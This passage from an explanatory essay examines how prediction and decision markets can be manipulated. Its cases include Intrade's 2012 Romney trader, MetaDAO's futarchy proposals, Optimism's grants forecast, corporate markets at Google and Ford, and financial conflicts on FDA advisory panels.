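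Rasooly and Rozzi also manipulated prices in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for about one US dollar per unit. They pushed each price up or down by four points, with bets that cost $15.72 on average. The gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and to 4.6 after six, a reversal of 42%. This was faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading on the previous day, the rate of reversal was about the same in both currencies. The experiment ended early because Manifold closed the redeemable markets.

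Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they bet only once in each market and didn't defend the new price. They also suspect that a much larger push would look less believable and might fade faster.

### A $6.9 million loss on Romney

One trader did bet to hold up Mitt Romney's price during the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed every trade in the election-winner market on Intrade, an Irish exchange. The trader placed about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over two years, and a third of the money bet on him in the last two weeks. He lost almost $6.9 million.

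On the afternoon of election day, the trader had large standing orders to buy Romney contracts at 28% to 30% and to sell Barack Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Anyone who wanted to move the prices past these levels first had to trade with him. Obama's price on the rival exchange Betfair rose as news arrived, while Intrade's barely moved. The trader spent more than $375,000 to hold the prices steady for 90 minutes from 7:30 pm. He withdrew at about 9 pm, when polls closed in the last swing state, and Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

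Other traders could see the gap between the exchanges but had trouble closing it. To profit from it, they had to keep deposits at both and exchange dollars for pounds. Filling all the trader's orders that evening would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. Few people were looking for mispriced contracts on either side anyway. Excluding those who traded on momentary price differences, only 6% of accounts, with 15% of the volume, bet on both candidates without a strong leaning.

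The trader's motive remains unproven. He may simply have thought that Romney's chances were better than the price implied, although Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi find it unlikely that he was protecting other investments, because the stock market didn't respond to the race in a way that would have made this work. They think he more plausibly wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout, but they doubt that he succeeded. Anyone could compare Intrade with Betfair, and people were sharing pictures of his strange orders online that afternoon.

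The Intrade manipulator's method complicates Deck and colleagues' finding that bids and offers stay informative. Bids and offers were his main tool, and an observer who counted them would have thought demand for Romney contracts was enormous. But their lopsidedness also exposed him.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much manipulation costs relative to what it can achieve. Deck and colleagues argue that earlier experiments gave manipulators only weak incentives, and manipulators in their own experiment did not bear their trading losses. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, a manipulator could gain 1,400 points by getting his chosen policy adopted instead of the right one, but started each round with cash and contracts worth only 250. The Intrade trader lost a huge amount for a bettor, but little compared with the more than $2.6 billion spent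 on the 2012 presidential race.

Traders also need their own reasons to think a price is wrong. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, 11 traders with widely different beliefs eventually undo about 40% of a five-point push, because each will risk only a limited amount of money. With 61 traders, they undo 82%. If the traders take the market price as their own estimate, they undo none of it. Racegoers may broadly agree about a horse's chances, which would help explain why Camerer's bets had no lasting effect. Many questions on Manifold had no other published forecast, so users had less reason to doubt the price.

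A trader with enough money can distort a price even when other traders are better informed. Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich, biased one, who needed about 40% of the market's capital to cause a meaningful error. That figure assumes he overvalued the contract by only ten points. By the paper's formula, the lasting error equals his share of the capital multiplied by his overvaluation, so a 40% share produces an error of four points. A contractor who bought as though a storm surge were certain could raise an 18% price to 20% with only 2.4% of the capital. This estimate is rough because the formula ignores contracts that traders already hold. The contractor would also have to keep replacing the money he lost to better-informed traders.

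Of all these studies, only Choo and colleagues' linked prices to a decision that changed what the traders earned. The urn experiments tied a choice to conditional prices, but their traders had no stake in which urn the computer chose. The observers in the other laboratory markets only made forecasts, and nobody had promised to act on the prices at the racetrack, in Iowa, on Manifold or on Intrade. The managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment could reject the price, which a trigger would not allow. In the manipulated markets, they adopted the right policy 51% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time. A trigger that always adopted the policy with the highest price would have been right 71% of the time and wrong 29% of the time. However, manipulators who knew about such a trigger might have traded differently, and no trades in the experiment were refunded, as some would be in a decision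 market.

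## What happened where market prices chose the policy?

Traders on MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, could trigger a decision by pushing prices, unlike those who did so on Manifold and Intrade. A programmer known as Proph3t launched MetaDAO in November 2023, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*, and its software carries out any proposal that its decision markets approve. MetaDAO also runs these markets for other organisations, which raise money by selling tokens through it.

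### How MetaDAO decides

Reith and Slusallek (2024), in *Security Peer Review*, describe the mechanism. Each proposal gets a pass market and a fail market for the organisation's own token. Suppose the token sells for $1 and a trader deposits $100. The software gives him 100 pass dollars and 100 fail dollars. He likes the proposal, so he spends his pass dollars on pass tokens at $1.05 each and gets about 95 of them. If the proposal passes, he swaps them for real tokens, one for one, and his fail dollars become worthless. If it fails, his pass tokens become worthless, but he swaps his fail dollars for $100. The refund works like Hanson's solar and wind coupons.

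Trading lasts three days, as Proph3t explains in Bankless' *How Futarchy Ends the Rug Pull Era* (2025). The software then compares the average pass and fail prices over that period. The proposal passes only if the pass price is higher by a set margin, which was 3% in one recent case.

Averaging prices over time makes last-minute manipulation expensive. To raise a 72-hour average by 2% in the final hour, a trader would have to raise the price by 144%. But Reith and Slusallek found that the averaging continued until someone closed the proposal, so a large price move could reverse the result after trading was supposed to have ended. MetaDAO accepted that risk for the time being but fixed a worse flaw, which would have let one proposal determine the result of another.

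The markets' only goal is a higher token price, and nobody measures whether a proposal achieved anything. If a proposal passes, a trader who bought pass tokens ends up with ordinary tokens and gains if their price later rises above what he paid.

### Attempts to buy tokens cheaply

In the best-known attempt to force a proposal through, a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Proph3t says that Hawkins put $250,000 into the markets and bid about twice the current price for pass tokens. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed. They didn't think the proposal would double the token's value, so they expected that if it passed, they could buy back later at a lower price and keep the difference.

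Those profits depended on the proposal passing. When it failed, the rules cancelled every trade in the pass market, so Hawkins got back whatever he had spent there and his opponents earned nothing from those trades. He could have lost money only in the fail market, for instance by selling tokens cheaply to push that price down. The $250,000 is therefore what he put at risk, and he may have lost far less.

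Hawkins stood to gain only the discount on a $50,000 purchase, so the attempt seems more like a test than a theft. MetaDAO concedes in its FAQ that anyone with enough capital can pass or fail any proposal, though it argues that unpopular proposals cost more to force through.

Hawkins and 0xNallok later drafted an offer in *Proposal 8* that was harder to abuse. Hawkins would spend $100,000 on up to 500 tokens, paying $200 each or the average pass price, whichever was higher. Pushing the average pass price above $200 would have got him fewer tokens for the same money.

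Traders have also turned down discounts for professional investors. In February 2024 they rejected an offer from the investment firm Pantera Capital. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that in October 2025 traders rejected a $6 million sale to two venture capital firms at 30% to 40% below the market price, even though MetaDAO's own small team had proposed it. The discount would have saved the buyers roughly $2.6 million to $4 million.

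Felipe Montealegre told Bankless that his fund, which has invested in MetaDAO, once bought heavily in a proposal's fail market because it thought the proposal would harm an organisation. He said the proposal failed "largely because of us". He considers this fair because the fund then had to own the tokens it had bought. If the fund was right about the proposal, the market worked as intended. But a fund that wanted to block a good proposal for private reasons could have made the same trades, with the same effect on prices.

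### Ranger Finance and P2P.me

Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. Token holders controlled the treasury, and the team received a $250,000 monthly allowance, according to Blockworks' *Ranger's ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset*. In March, a group of holders proposed closing the treasury and returning the money because they believed the team had misled buyers. Blockworks' *Kraken cracks the Fed* reports that the team had claimed $5 billion in trading volume and $2 million in revenue, when the true figures were about $2 billion and $500,000. During trading, the pass price was about 7% above the fail price, and the proposal passed.

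Holders recovered more than $5 million. By May, Ranger was closing and could not fully pay its staff and suppliers, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*. Co-founder Barrett Williams partly blamed the liquidation. He also admitted that the company had expanded beyond what it could afford and said that a hack of Drift, another trading platform, had used up Ranger's remaining capital.

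The liquidation may well have been right for the token holders. It was also fairly easy to price, since traders mainly had to compare a share of the remaining cash with a share in a company whose figures they no longer trusted. The decision did not take the unpaid staff's losses into account, because those losses don't lower the token's price.

The P2P.me case tested the people behind MetaDAO more than its markets. In March 2026, P2P.me, a service for exchanging cryptocurrency and ordinary money, was selling tokens through MetaDAO when investors noticed that P2P.me's team had bet on Polymarket about how much the sale would raise. The team first dismissed questions and then admitted to the bets, according to SolanaFloor's *唯一の出口は通過すること* (2026). Proph3t disapproved of the bets but doubted that they justified cancelling the sale. MetaDAO extended the sale and offered investors refunds.

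No decision market made that choice. Critics wanted MetaDAO to cancel the sale. Defenders pointed out that holders could still liquidate P2P.me later, as Ranger's holders had, but that safeguard works only after investors have paid.

### The Optimism grants contest

Optimism, which coordinates a group of blockchains called the Superchain, tried a decision market based on a measured outcome instead of a token price. In 2025 it asked forecasters how much each project's deposits on the Superchain would grow over 84 days if the project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The five projects with the highest forecasts would each get that grant. Optimism announced 23 candidates but counted 22 in its results.

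Forecasters risked no money of their own. Newcomers received 50 play tokens, and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) lists prizes of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 OP for the three best forecasters, and another 4,000 OP shared among the next 27. A single grant was worth ten times this 10,000 OP total, so anyone connected with a candidate had far more to gain from winning the grant than from forecasting well. Opening extra accounts was an obvious way to get more influence, and Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters.

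Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) compares the winners with the choices of its Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants.

| Project | Predicted growth in deposits | Rank given by the council |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | below 10 |

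The forecasts add up to about $239 million in growth. A council member who commented on the results put the actual growth at about $31 million, roughly an eighth of that. Rocket Pool, the favourite, gained nothing, apparently because people had misunderstood which deposits would count.

*Optimism* suggests that play money encouraged inflated forecasts and that some people may have traded to win grants for particular projects. It also suggests that the opening forecast of $50 million may have kept forecasts high. The ten highest forecasts all ended between $37 million and $59 million, so many traders may have adjusted the opening figure only slightly.

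If every forecast is too high by a similar amount, the ranking can still be right, but this ranking rested on tiny differences. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* (2025) gives the closing prices for fifth and sixth place, which differ by the equivalent of about $36,000 in predicted growth. On Optimism's forum, a participant who had started with 100 play tokens wrote that he could have changed the top five by reversing his own bets. Others complained that teams could easily coordinate to support their own projects. None of this proves that anyone manipulated the result, but doing so would have taken little play money.

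Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's five projects than in the council's top five, mainly because the market chose Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst on either list. The two lists differed in only three projects, so one lucky choice could easily account for the gap.

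The council was also a poor comparison. The same council member said that the council normally studies detailed plans but had received little more than a list of names, and suggested that a random selection would have been a better control. Optimism replied that the council had been free to follow its usual process.

The grants may not have caused the growth. Optimism compared projects just above and just below the cut-off and at first found a benefit, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after it accounted for each project's growth before the grants. The market may therefore have been better at picking projects that were already growing than projects that a grant would help.

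### Stealing through an honest-looking vote

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that organisations like MetaDAO can't safely let anyone submit proposals and let market prices alone decide which ones pass. In its simplest example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that the organisation doesn't need. The payment would lower the value of each token from $1.00 to $0.98. For the proposal to pass, the pass price must be 2% above the $1.00 fail price, so the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02.

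He does this by buying every pass token offered below that price. If the proposal passes, he has paid $1.02 for tokens worth $0.98, a loss of four cents on each. His opponents must therefore sell him 25 million tokens to wipe out the $1 million he receives when it passes. If they sell only 10 million, he needs $10.2 million in capital to buy them, loses $400,000 on them and ends up $600,000 ahead. If the proposal fails, he gets a refund and loses only the cost of submitting it.

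A payment of $1 million that takes 2% off the token's value implies an organisation worth about $50 million, or 50 million tokens. Opponents would therefore have to sell half of all the tokens. Without the 2% margin, the proposer would lose only two cents on each token, and opponents would have to sell every one. With a 3% margin, he would lose five cents, and they would have to sell only 20 million. A wider margin makes theft more expensive, but it also blocks good proposals whose benefits are smaller than the margin.

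Holders who dislike the proposal may still not want to sell. Someone who sells a pass token gives up his stake in the organisation if the proposal passes, and a holder who expects the token to do well over the next few years may accept a 2% loss to keep that stake. An outsider could buy tokens on the ordinary market and sell them to the proposer, but he would first have to find holders willing to sell. The post suggests letting outsiders sell pass tokens they don't own. This would bring in more opponents, though each would risk a loss if the proposal turned out to be better than it looked.

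The post describes four other routes:

- A proposer can promise useful work but do it only if opponents sell so many tokens that holding up the price would cost more than the work.
- He can submit a proposal while an important detail is unresolved, so that decision selection bias raises the pass price, as in the growth campaign discussed earlier.
- He can keep the terms secret, so that sceptics hesitate to bet against him in case the hidden terms are good.
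- He can threaten to harm the organisation if it refuses, which lowers the fail price until even an overpriced deal looks better than rejection.

The suggested defence is a group of reviewers who reject vague, abusive or threatening proposals before trading starts. The post acknowledges that corrupt reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block everyone else's. It leaves open whether a better design exists but identifies no other defence that covers all five routes.

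The reader who would have taken 5% to 10% off a cooperative's tokens over one unneeded hire replied that if an organisation let itself be robbed, holders would mark it down by much more than the amount stolen. He cited the economist David Friedman's argument that someone who pays even a small tribute should expect larger demands, because refusing to pay anything was the only natural place to stop. In the $1 million example, a 5% markdown would reduce the number of tokens opponents must sell from 25 million to about 14 million. A 10% markdown would reduce it to about 8 million, so the proposer would lose money if opponents sold 10 million.

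One reply is that futarchy can still stop the losses after one bad payment, because the next proposal must pass the same price test. Approving that payment might encourage more thieves, but it might also attract more traders and lead to stricter rules against theft. Approval could also be a sign that the organisation was already easy to rob. In that case the markdown comes from decision selection bias, so an organisation that removed the bias to get more accurate prices would also lose the protection the markdown provides. Many holders might still refuse to sell at the reduced value.

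The reply shows that the threshold of 25 million tokens could be much too high. The author's last point is harder to answer, because even a threshold of 8 million protects nobody if holders sell only 5 million. Hawkins's opponents sold readily, but he was bidding twice the market price, while a thief following the post's example would bid only 2% above it.

### Small markets and interested witnesses

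The documented cases provide little evidence about that kind of theft. In early 2024, each of MetaDAO's markets had between $100,000 and $500,000 in trading, according to Proph3t. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* reports that a proposal to buy out the holders of a token called ZKFG passed in June 2026 with $647,450 traded. Its pass price was about 4.5% above its fail price. One rich trader could have a large effect in markets this small, but there has also been less to steal.

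Supporters and critics both suggest that these markets work best against clearly harmful proposals. Montealegre told Bankless that their most important use is blocking obvious abuses, such as a team sending the treasury to its own accounts, rather than deciding difficult questions. The gatekeeper post finds that its $1 million trick works best when the harm is mild, because more people sell when a proposal is clearly destructive. Traders' refusal to sell MetaDAO's tokens at a 30% discount fits both views.

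With a measured goal, an organisation could aim for something other than a higher token price. Weidener and Shilina, in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, prefer such goals for organisations that fund research, because these organisations' tokens trade thinly and tend to follow the wider cryptocurrency market. But someone has to define the measure, and the confusion over Rocket Pool shows that a grant can go to the wrong project when the definition is badly understood.

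Most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Proph3t and Montealegre both gain if MetaDAO succeeds, and Optimism assessed its own contest, though it was frank about the failures. Weidener and Shilina's paper was peer-reviewed, but they ran no markets. They compared past votes at VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, with what futarchy would have chosen, and found complete agreement. However, they estimated the results of passing and rejecting each proposal themselves, already knowing how the votes had gone, and they caution that the exercise does not validate decisions made by markets.

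## How do employees forecast projects on which their jobs depend?

In a company's internal prediction market, only employees can trade, the prizes are small, and the people who know most about a project are often the ones whose salaries depend on it. By contrast, anyone with enough money could bet against Ben Hawkins when he tried to force his proposal through MetaDAO. A project's team knows that managers can see the price and might cancel the project if the price is low, so the team has a reason to keep it high. If managers are likely to rescue the project instead, honest pessimists may stay out of the market, as they do when a supervisor reliably rescues weak banks.

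Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, report that Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and that employees had bet heavily against the hire. An executive joked at a company-wide meeting about "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans for the team and made the hire in the following quarter.

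### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Quotas and budgets also give employees reasons to hide what they know when they make ordinary company forecasts, as Chen and Plott (2002) note in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*. A salesperson who predicts a good quarter, for example, may get a higher target.

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and the California Institute of Technology began a joint project to test whether markets could draw out what employees knew. They made twelve predictions over three years, mostly of a product's monthly sales three months ahead. They chose a few employees from different parts of the business and gave them contracts and a little cash. Each contract paid $1 if sales fell within a certain range. Trading lasted a week, at lunchtime and in the evenings, so that it would not distract from work.

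The markets did better than the company's usual methods, but twelve predictions are too few to show how much such markets help in general. In a later test at Intel, pooled forecasts beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied much larger markets at three companies. One was Google, whose markets Cowgill had helped to create. Another was Koch Industries, which makes and transports basic materials such as chemicals and fuel.

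| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Rewards | $10,000 in prizes a quarter | a few $100 gift certificates | publicity for the best traders |
| Forecasts compared with experts' | demand for products | weekly car sales | economic figures |
| Reduction in average squared error | 27% | 26% | 8% to 9% |

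The typical error of Ford's market was about 14% smaller than that of the company's experts, though with only 78 forecasts to compare, this could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Ford's result is the most impressive because its experts forecast sales for a living, and the company used their figures to plan production. At Google and Koch, the "expert" was a knowledgeable employee who helped set up the contracts by dividing the possible results into equally likely ranges or naming a midpoint. These employees may have put less effort into their figures.

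The comparison between employees and experts at Google covers only forecasts of demand. Employees were most optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, but there were no expert forecasts of completion dates. Other things being equal, contracts that paid if a project met its deadline were overpriced by about 24 percentage points. Contracts on demand were overpriced by only four points, which could be due to chance, and employees were too pessimistic about outside news that would be good for Google. The evidence that employees can beat experts therefore comes from subjects on which they had less reason to mislead anyone.

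Koch's traders showed almost no bias, but they bet mainly on things they couldn't control, such as commodity prices and elections.

At Ford, contracts on whether customers would like new car features were overpriced by about 11 points on average. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and cancelled no trades, so decision selection bias, the explanation that *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* offered, can't be the cause. Because employees could bet on a feature's success only by buying, the overpricing may reflect either excessive optimism or a preference for buying over selling. The summary of the paper's published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz 2015) mentions optimism only at Google.

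### Strategy or wishful thinking?

Some of the evidence from Google is consistent with deliberate distortion. Traders were most optimistic about deadlines, where a high price could make a team look good to its managers. Friends of a project's members bet more optimistically on it than other traders did. The members themselves were also more optimistic, but that result could be due to chance. Members and their friends together made about 10% of the trades.

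Other evidence is consistent with wishful thinking or inexperience. After Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes for the company cost three to four points more, and the effect vanished within about two days. Someone trying to protect a project would have no obvious reason to forecast more optimistically after a rise in the share price. New employees were also more optimistic. Google advised teams to set targets that they would meet only 65% of the time, and new employees, most of whom had come straight from university, may have mistaken these targets for forecasts.

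Optimism in Google's markets fell from about 21 points in April 2005 to essentially nothing by September 2007. Employees presumably still wanted to impress their managers, so the decline looks more like learning than a change of strategy. Traders with better records bet against the optimists, and unsuccessful traders were more likely to stop trading. But prices could have become accurate even if project members were still exaggerating, because other traders may have learned to correct for it.

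Dan Schwarz, who launched a second internal market at Google in 2020, writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that he found the same optimism there. That would make sense if each new group of traders had to learn to avoid it.

To test whether employees are optimistic because of wishful thinking or because they want to influence managers, a company could run two identical markets and let managers see the prices in only one. Wishful thinkers would be equally optimistic in both, while people trying to influence managers would be more optimistic in the market that managers could see. The company could also check whether optimism rises just before budget reviews. Either test would need many projects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered randomly choosing which of Google's objectives would have markets, to learn whether a market changed a project's result, but calculated that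 even Google had too few objectives to detect a plausible effect.

### Changing the result instead of the price

Employees can also win a bet by changing the outcome, which economists call outcome manipulation. Suppose market prices imply an 80% chance that a software release will be on time. An engineer agrees with that estimate but could delay the release by holding back his part. He gets a $500 bonus if the release is on time, so his expected bonus is $400 if he does his job. Contracts that pay $1 if the release is late cost 20 cents each.

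| He spends on "late" contracts | Profit if he causes a delay | Expected bonus if he does his job |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $200 | $400 |
| $100 | $400 | $400 |
| $200 | $800 | $400 |

Sabotage pays once the employee can spend more than $100, assuming his buying doesn't raise the price and nobody catches him. The delay could cost the company far more than he earns.

A proper scoring rule can't deter an employee who makes the result match his forecast. If he pushed the market's estimate of the chance of a delay up to 90% and then caused one, the forecast would look like an excellent warning. A record of accuracy therefore doesn't show that nobody interfered with the results.

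The incentive can also help a company. A trader who has bet on success has a reason to work harder, and Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, study what happens when people on both sides of a bet can influence the project. Optimists bet on success and try to bring it about, while pessimists do the opposite. Effort is costly, and each extra bit costs more than the last. In equilibrium, a trader keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals

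(π − p) / A,

where π is his belief about the chance of success, p is the market price and A measures his dislike of risk. A negative value means that he works against the project.

Suppose two traders dislike risk equally, the price is 30%, and the optimist believes the chance is 40%. In the model, the pessimist then believes it is 21.6%. If the cost of effort grows with its square, the optimist puts in 10 units of effort for every 8.4 that the pessimist puts in against him. The project gains 1.6 units from a total of 18.4, so about 91% of the traders' effort cancels out.

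Two such traders, on balance, help the project when the price is below 50% and harm it when the price is above 50%. That is worrying for a company whose projects usually succeed. However, the model assumes that traders care about the project only because of their bets. Most employees would also lose something if their project failed, which should discourage sabotage. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how common outcome manipulation is.

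Employees might also cooperate. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das consider two traders who each control half of the result. Suppose the market opens at 50% and uses the quadratic score on the $1,000 scale. The first trader lowers the price to 25%, the second lowers it to zero, and neither does his part. The first earns $187.50 and the second $62.50. They don't need to agree on this beforehand. The first trader stops at 25% because if he went any lower, the second could earn more by raising the price to 50% and doing his own half.

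The final price matches the result exactly but contains almost no information about what either trader originally knew. This changes only if the second trader is very likely to stay out of the market and do his job honestly, because the first must then forecast what the second will do. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, the traders collude unless the chance that the second stays out is above about 95%. Collusion should be harder on a project with hundreds of contributors, where two people control much less of the result.

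A company could instead use payments that never reward harmful actions. The asymmetric score does this for a single adviser but not in a market, where anyone who lowers the forecast profits from failure. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) prove that, in the worst case, avoiding such rewards requires multiplying the total payment by a factor roughly proportional to the number of forecasters.

### Safeguards and their side effects

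Low stakes are the simplest protection against sabotage. With a $50 limit, the engineer would gain too little to make sabotage worthwhile. Hewlett-Packard supplied the small sums its employees traded with. Google gave everyone the same amount of play money each quarter and converted what was left at the end into raffle tickets, for prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader. But low stakes also make it cheap to distort a price. A manager defending a $1 million budget would hardly notice losing $50, and colleagues who knew better would gain little by correcting the price.

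Hewlett-Packard kept traders' names secret, although everyone could follow each trader's bets by number. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, point out that betting anonymously is less risky than speaking up, but that convincing people they are anonymous takes extra work. Anonymity also hides who has a stake in the project, which makes it harder for other traders to allow for bias in those people's bets.

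Companies can also limit who trades. Ford admitted only employees with relevant expertise, in departments such as marketing and engineering, and Koch invited 58 people, of whom 57 took part. Limiting access protects secrets and keeps out uninformed traders, but it leaves fewer disinterested colleagues to correct a project's own team. Google let everyone trade, and its engineers as a group bet profitably against the market's biases. Because the markets were open to everyone, Google had to leave out its most sensitive projects. It also ran no markets on its advertising revenue, which would have given employees inside information about the company's shares. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, argues that rules against insider trading may discourage companies from trying internal markets.

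Another safeguard is to keep the market price from deciding a project's budget by itself. Ford combined its market forecasts with the focus groups' actual reactions, though it later said that trading had contributed to its decision to drop an in-car vacuum cleaner. A company can also avoid the problem by asking about outside events, as Koch did. Schwarz recommends forecasting competitors' progress, because employees have less reason to distort those forecasts and managers have less reason to resent them. But managers learn little about their own projects from such forecasts, and Yagudin and colleagues note that even an accurate forecast has little value if it doesn't change any decisions.

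### Why companies dropped these markets

Manipulation plays little part in most accounts of why these markets closed. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended along with its university collaboration. Google designed its first market as a trial for a public product, but US gambling law was an obstacle, and the market closed in 2011 after most of the team had left. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon internal markets than they are about why. They suggest that good questions are hard to write, that betting against colleagues hurts morale, and that the staff time may cost more than the forecasts are worth. Their very rough estimate of the staff time at Google is $1.5 million in wages, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million.

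Managers may also have priorities other than accuracy. By late 2022, about 15,000 Google employees had bet in Schwarz's market, but few managers would give it resources. Most of those who planned computer purchases for data centres accepted that it would improve their forecasts, but the company rewarded them for making the process transparent and easy to adjust, so they had little to gain from greater accuracy. At Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, a vice president told Schwarz that a market would help spread safety figures between divisions, but that his own division was trying to restrict that information.

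In some cases, managers seem to have disliked the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The managers may not have wanted their performance measured so clearly, or they may have already known about the problems and not wanted the staff to find out. Companies that close a market for these reasons are probably less likely to share its data, so the published studies may make internal markets seem more acceptable to managers than they are.

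Google's second market was still running in August 2024, and Anthropic announced an internal market for its decision-makers that summer. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* described a trial that didn't use real money. The app looks more like a future product than a tool for forecasting Meta's own projects.

Employers have less control when employees bet on public markets. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) reports allegations that KPMG and Google employees used inside information to profit on these markets. At least half of the US banks that regulators consider most important to the financial system now restrict their employees' personal bets (Haque, 2026, *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*). A company's limit on bets in its own market would not stop an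 engineer from spending $10,000 on 20-cent contracts in a public market and making $40,000 by delaying the release.

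## Do stakes bend the judgments of expert panels and official forecasters?

Employees who distort an internal market risk losing at least a small prize. Expert panelists and official budget forecasters usually risk nothing, because nobody pays them for accuracy, yet their judgments can move far larger sums.

The best-studied panels advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell. Its committees discuss the evidence in public and often vote on whether it should approve a drug. The FDA makes the final decision, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. A vote therefore does not automatically trigger a decision, but it carries weight. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* finds that the FDA acted in line with most recommendations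 between 2010 and 2021. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more often the side that favoured approval.

Federal law generally bars panel members from meetings that could affect their own finances. The FDA can waive this rule if it needs a member's expertise or considers the interest too small to matter.

### Financial ties and votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie to a company that the meeting could affect. Members were excluded from the meeting in only 1% of their appearances.

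Seventy-six meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Members with any tie were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Oddly, the difference came from members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who were 20% more likely to vote for it. Members with ties to the maker seemed less likely to vote for it, but that estimate was based on 11 meetings and could easily be due to chance.

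The FDA took these results as a sign that members tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggest instead that people with ties to any drug company may think well of the industry in general.

The FDA then paid a consulting firm to extend the study to early 2008 and to committees on vaccines and medical devices. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The largest study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members and separates members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors.

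| | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues | Pham-Kanter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2001–2004 | 2001–2008 | 1997–2011 |
| Meetings in the voting analysis | 76 | 172 | 379 |
| Members with ties to the drug's maker | 26% less likely to support it (may be chance) | 15% less likely (may be chance) | 49% higher odds of support if they had no other ties |
| Members with ties to a competitor | 20% more likely to support it | 13% more likely (may be chance) | no detectable bias |
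| Results that would change without conflicted members | 0 of 76 | 7 of 139 | |

If a member with no ties had a 60% chance of supporting a drug, Pham-Kanter's estimates would imply a 69% chance for a similar member with ties only to its maker, and an 88% chance for one who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. For members with ties to both the maker and its competitors, the chance would be about 63%, too close to 60% to count as a difference. The earlier studies did not separate exclusive ties from multiple ones, which may be why they missed the effect.

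Even real bias in individual votes seldom changes the result. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question works like a median, so one biased member matters only when the others are almost evenly split. Ackerley and colleagues found seven results that would have changed without the conflicted members. Six of those changes would have created or broken a tie. The only outright reversal would have been of a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of the nasal flu vaccine FluMist outweighed its risks for young children.

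Lurie and colleagues also found that removing conflicted members would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. These counts overstate the evidence of bias because many of the votes were unanimous, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin. Among the larger study's divided votes, removing members with ties to the maker made the margin less favourable 19 times and more favourable 18 times.

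The danger is greatest when the vote is close, as in the flood-barrier example. In 2005 a panel considered three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that had raised fears about heart attacks. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Neither count of changed results includes this meeting, because the FDA classed it as a discussion of a general topic.

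### Did the ties cause the votes?

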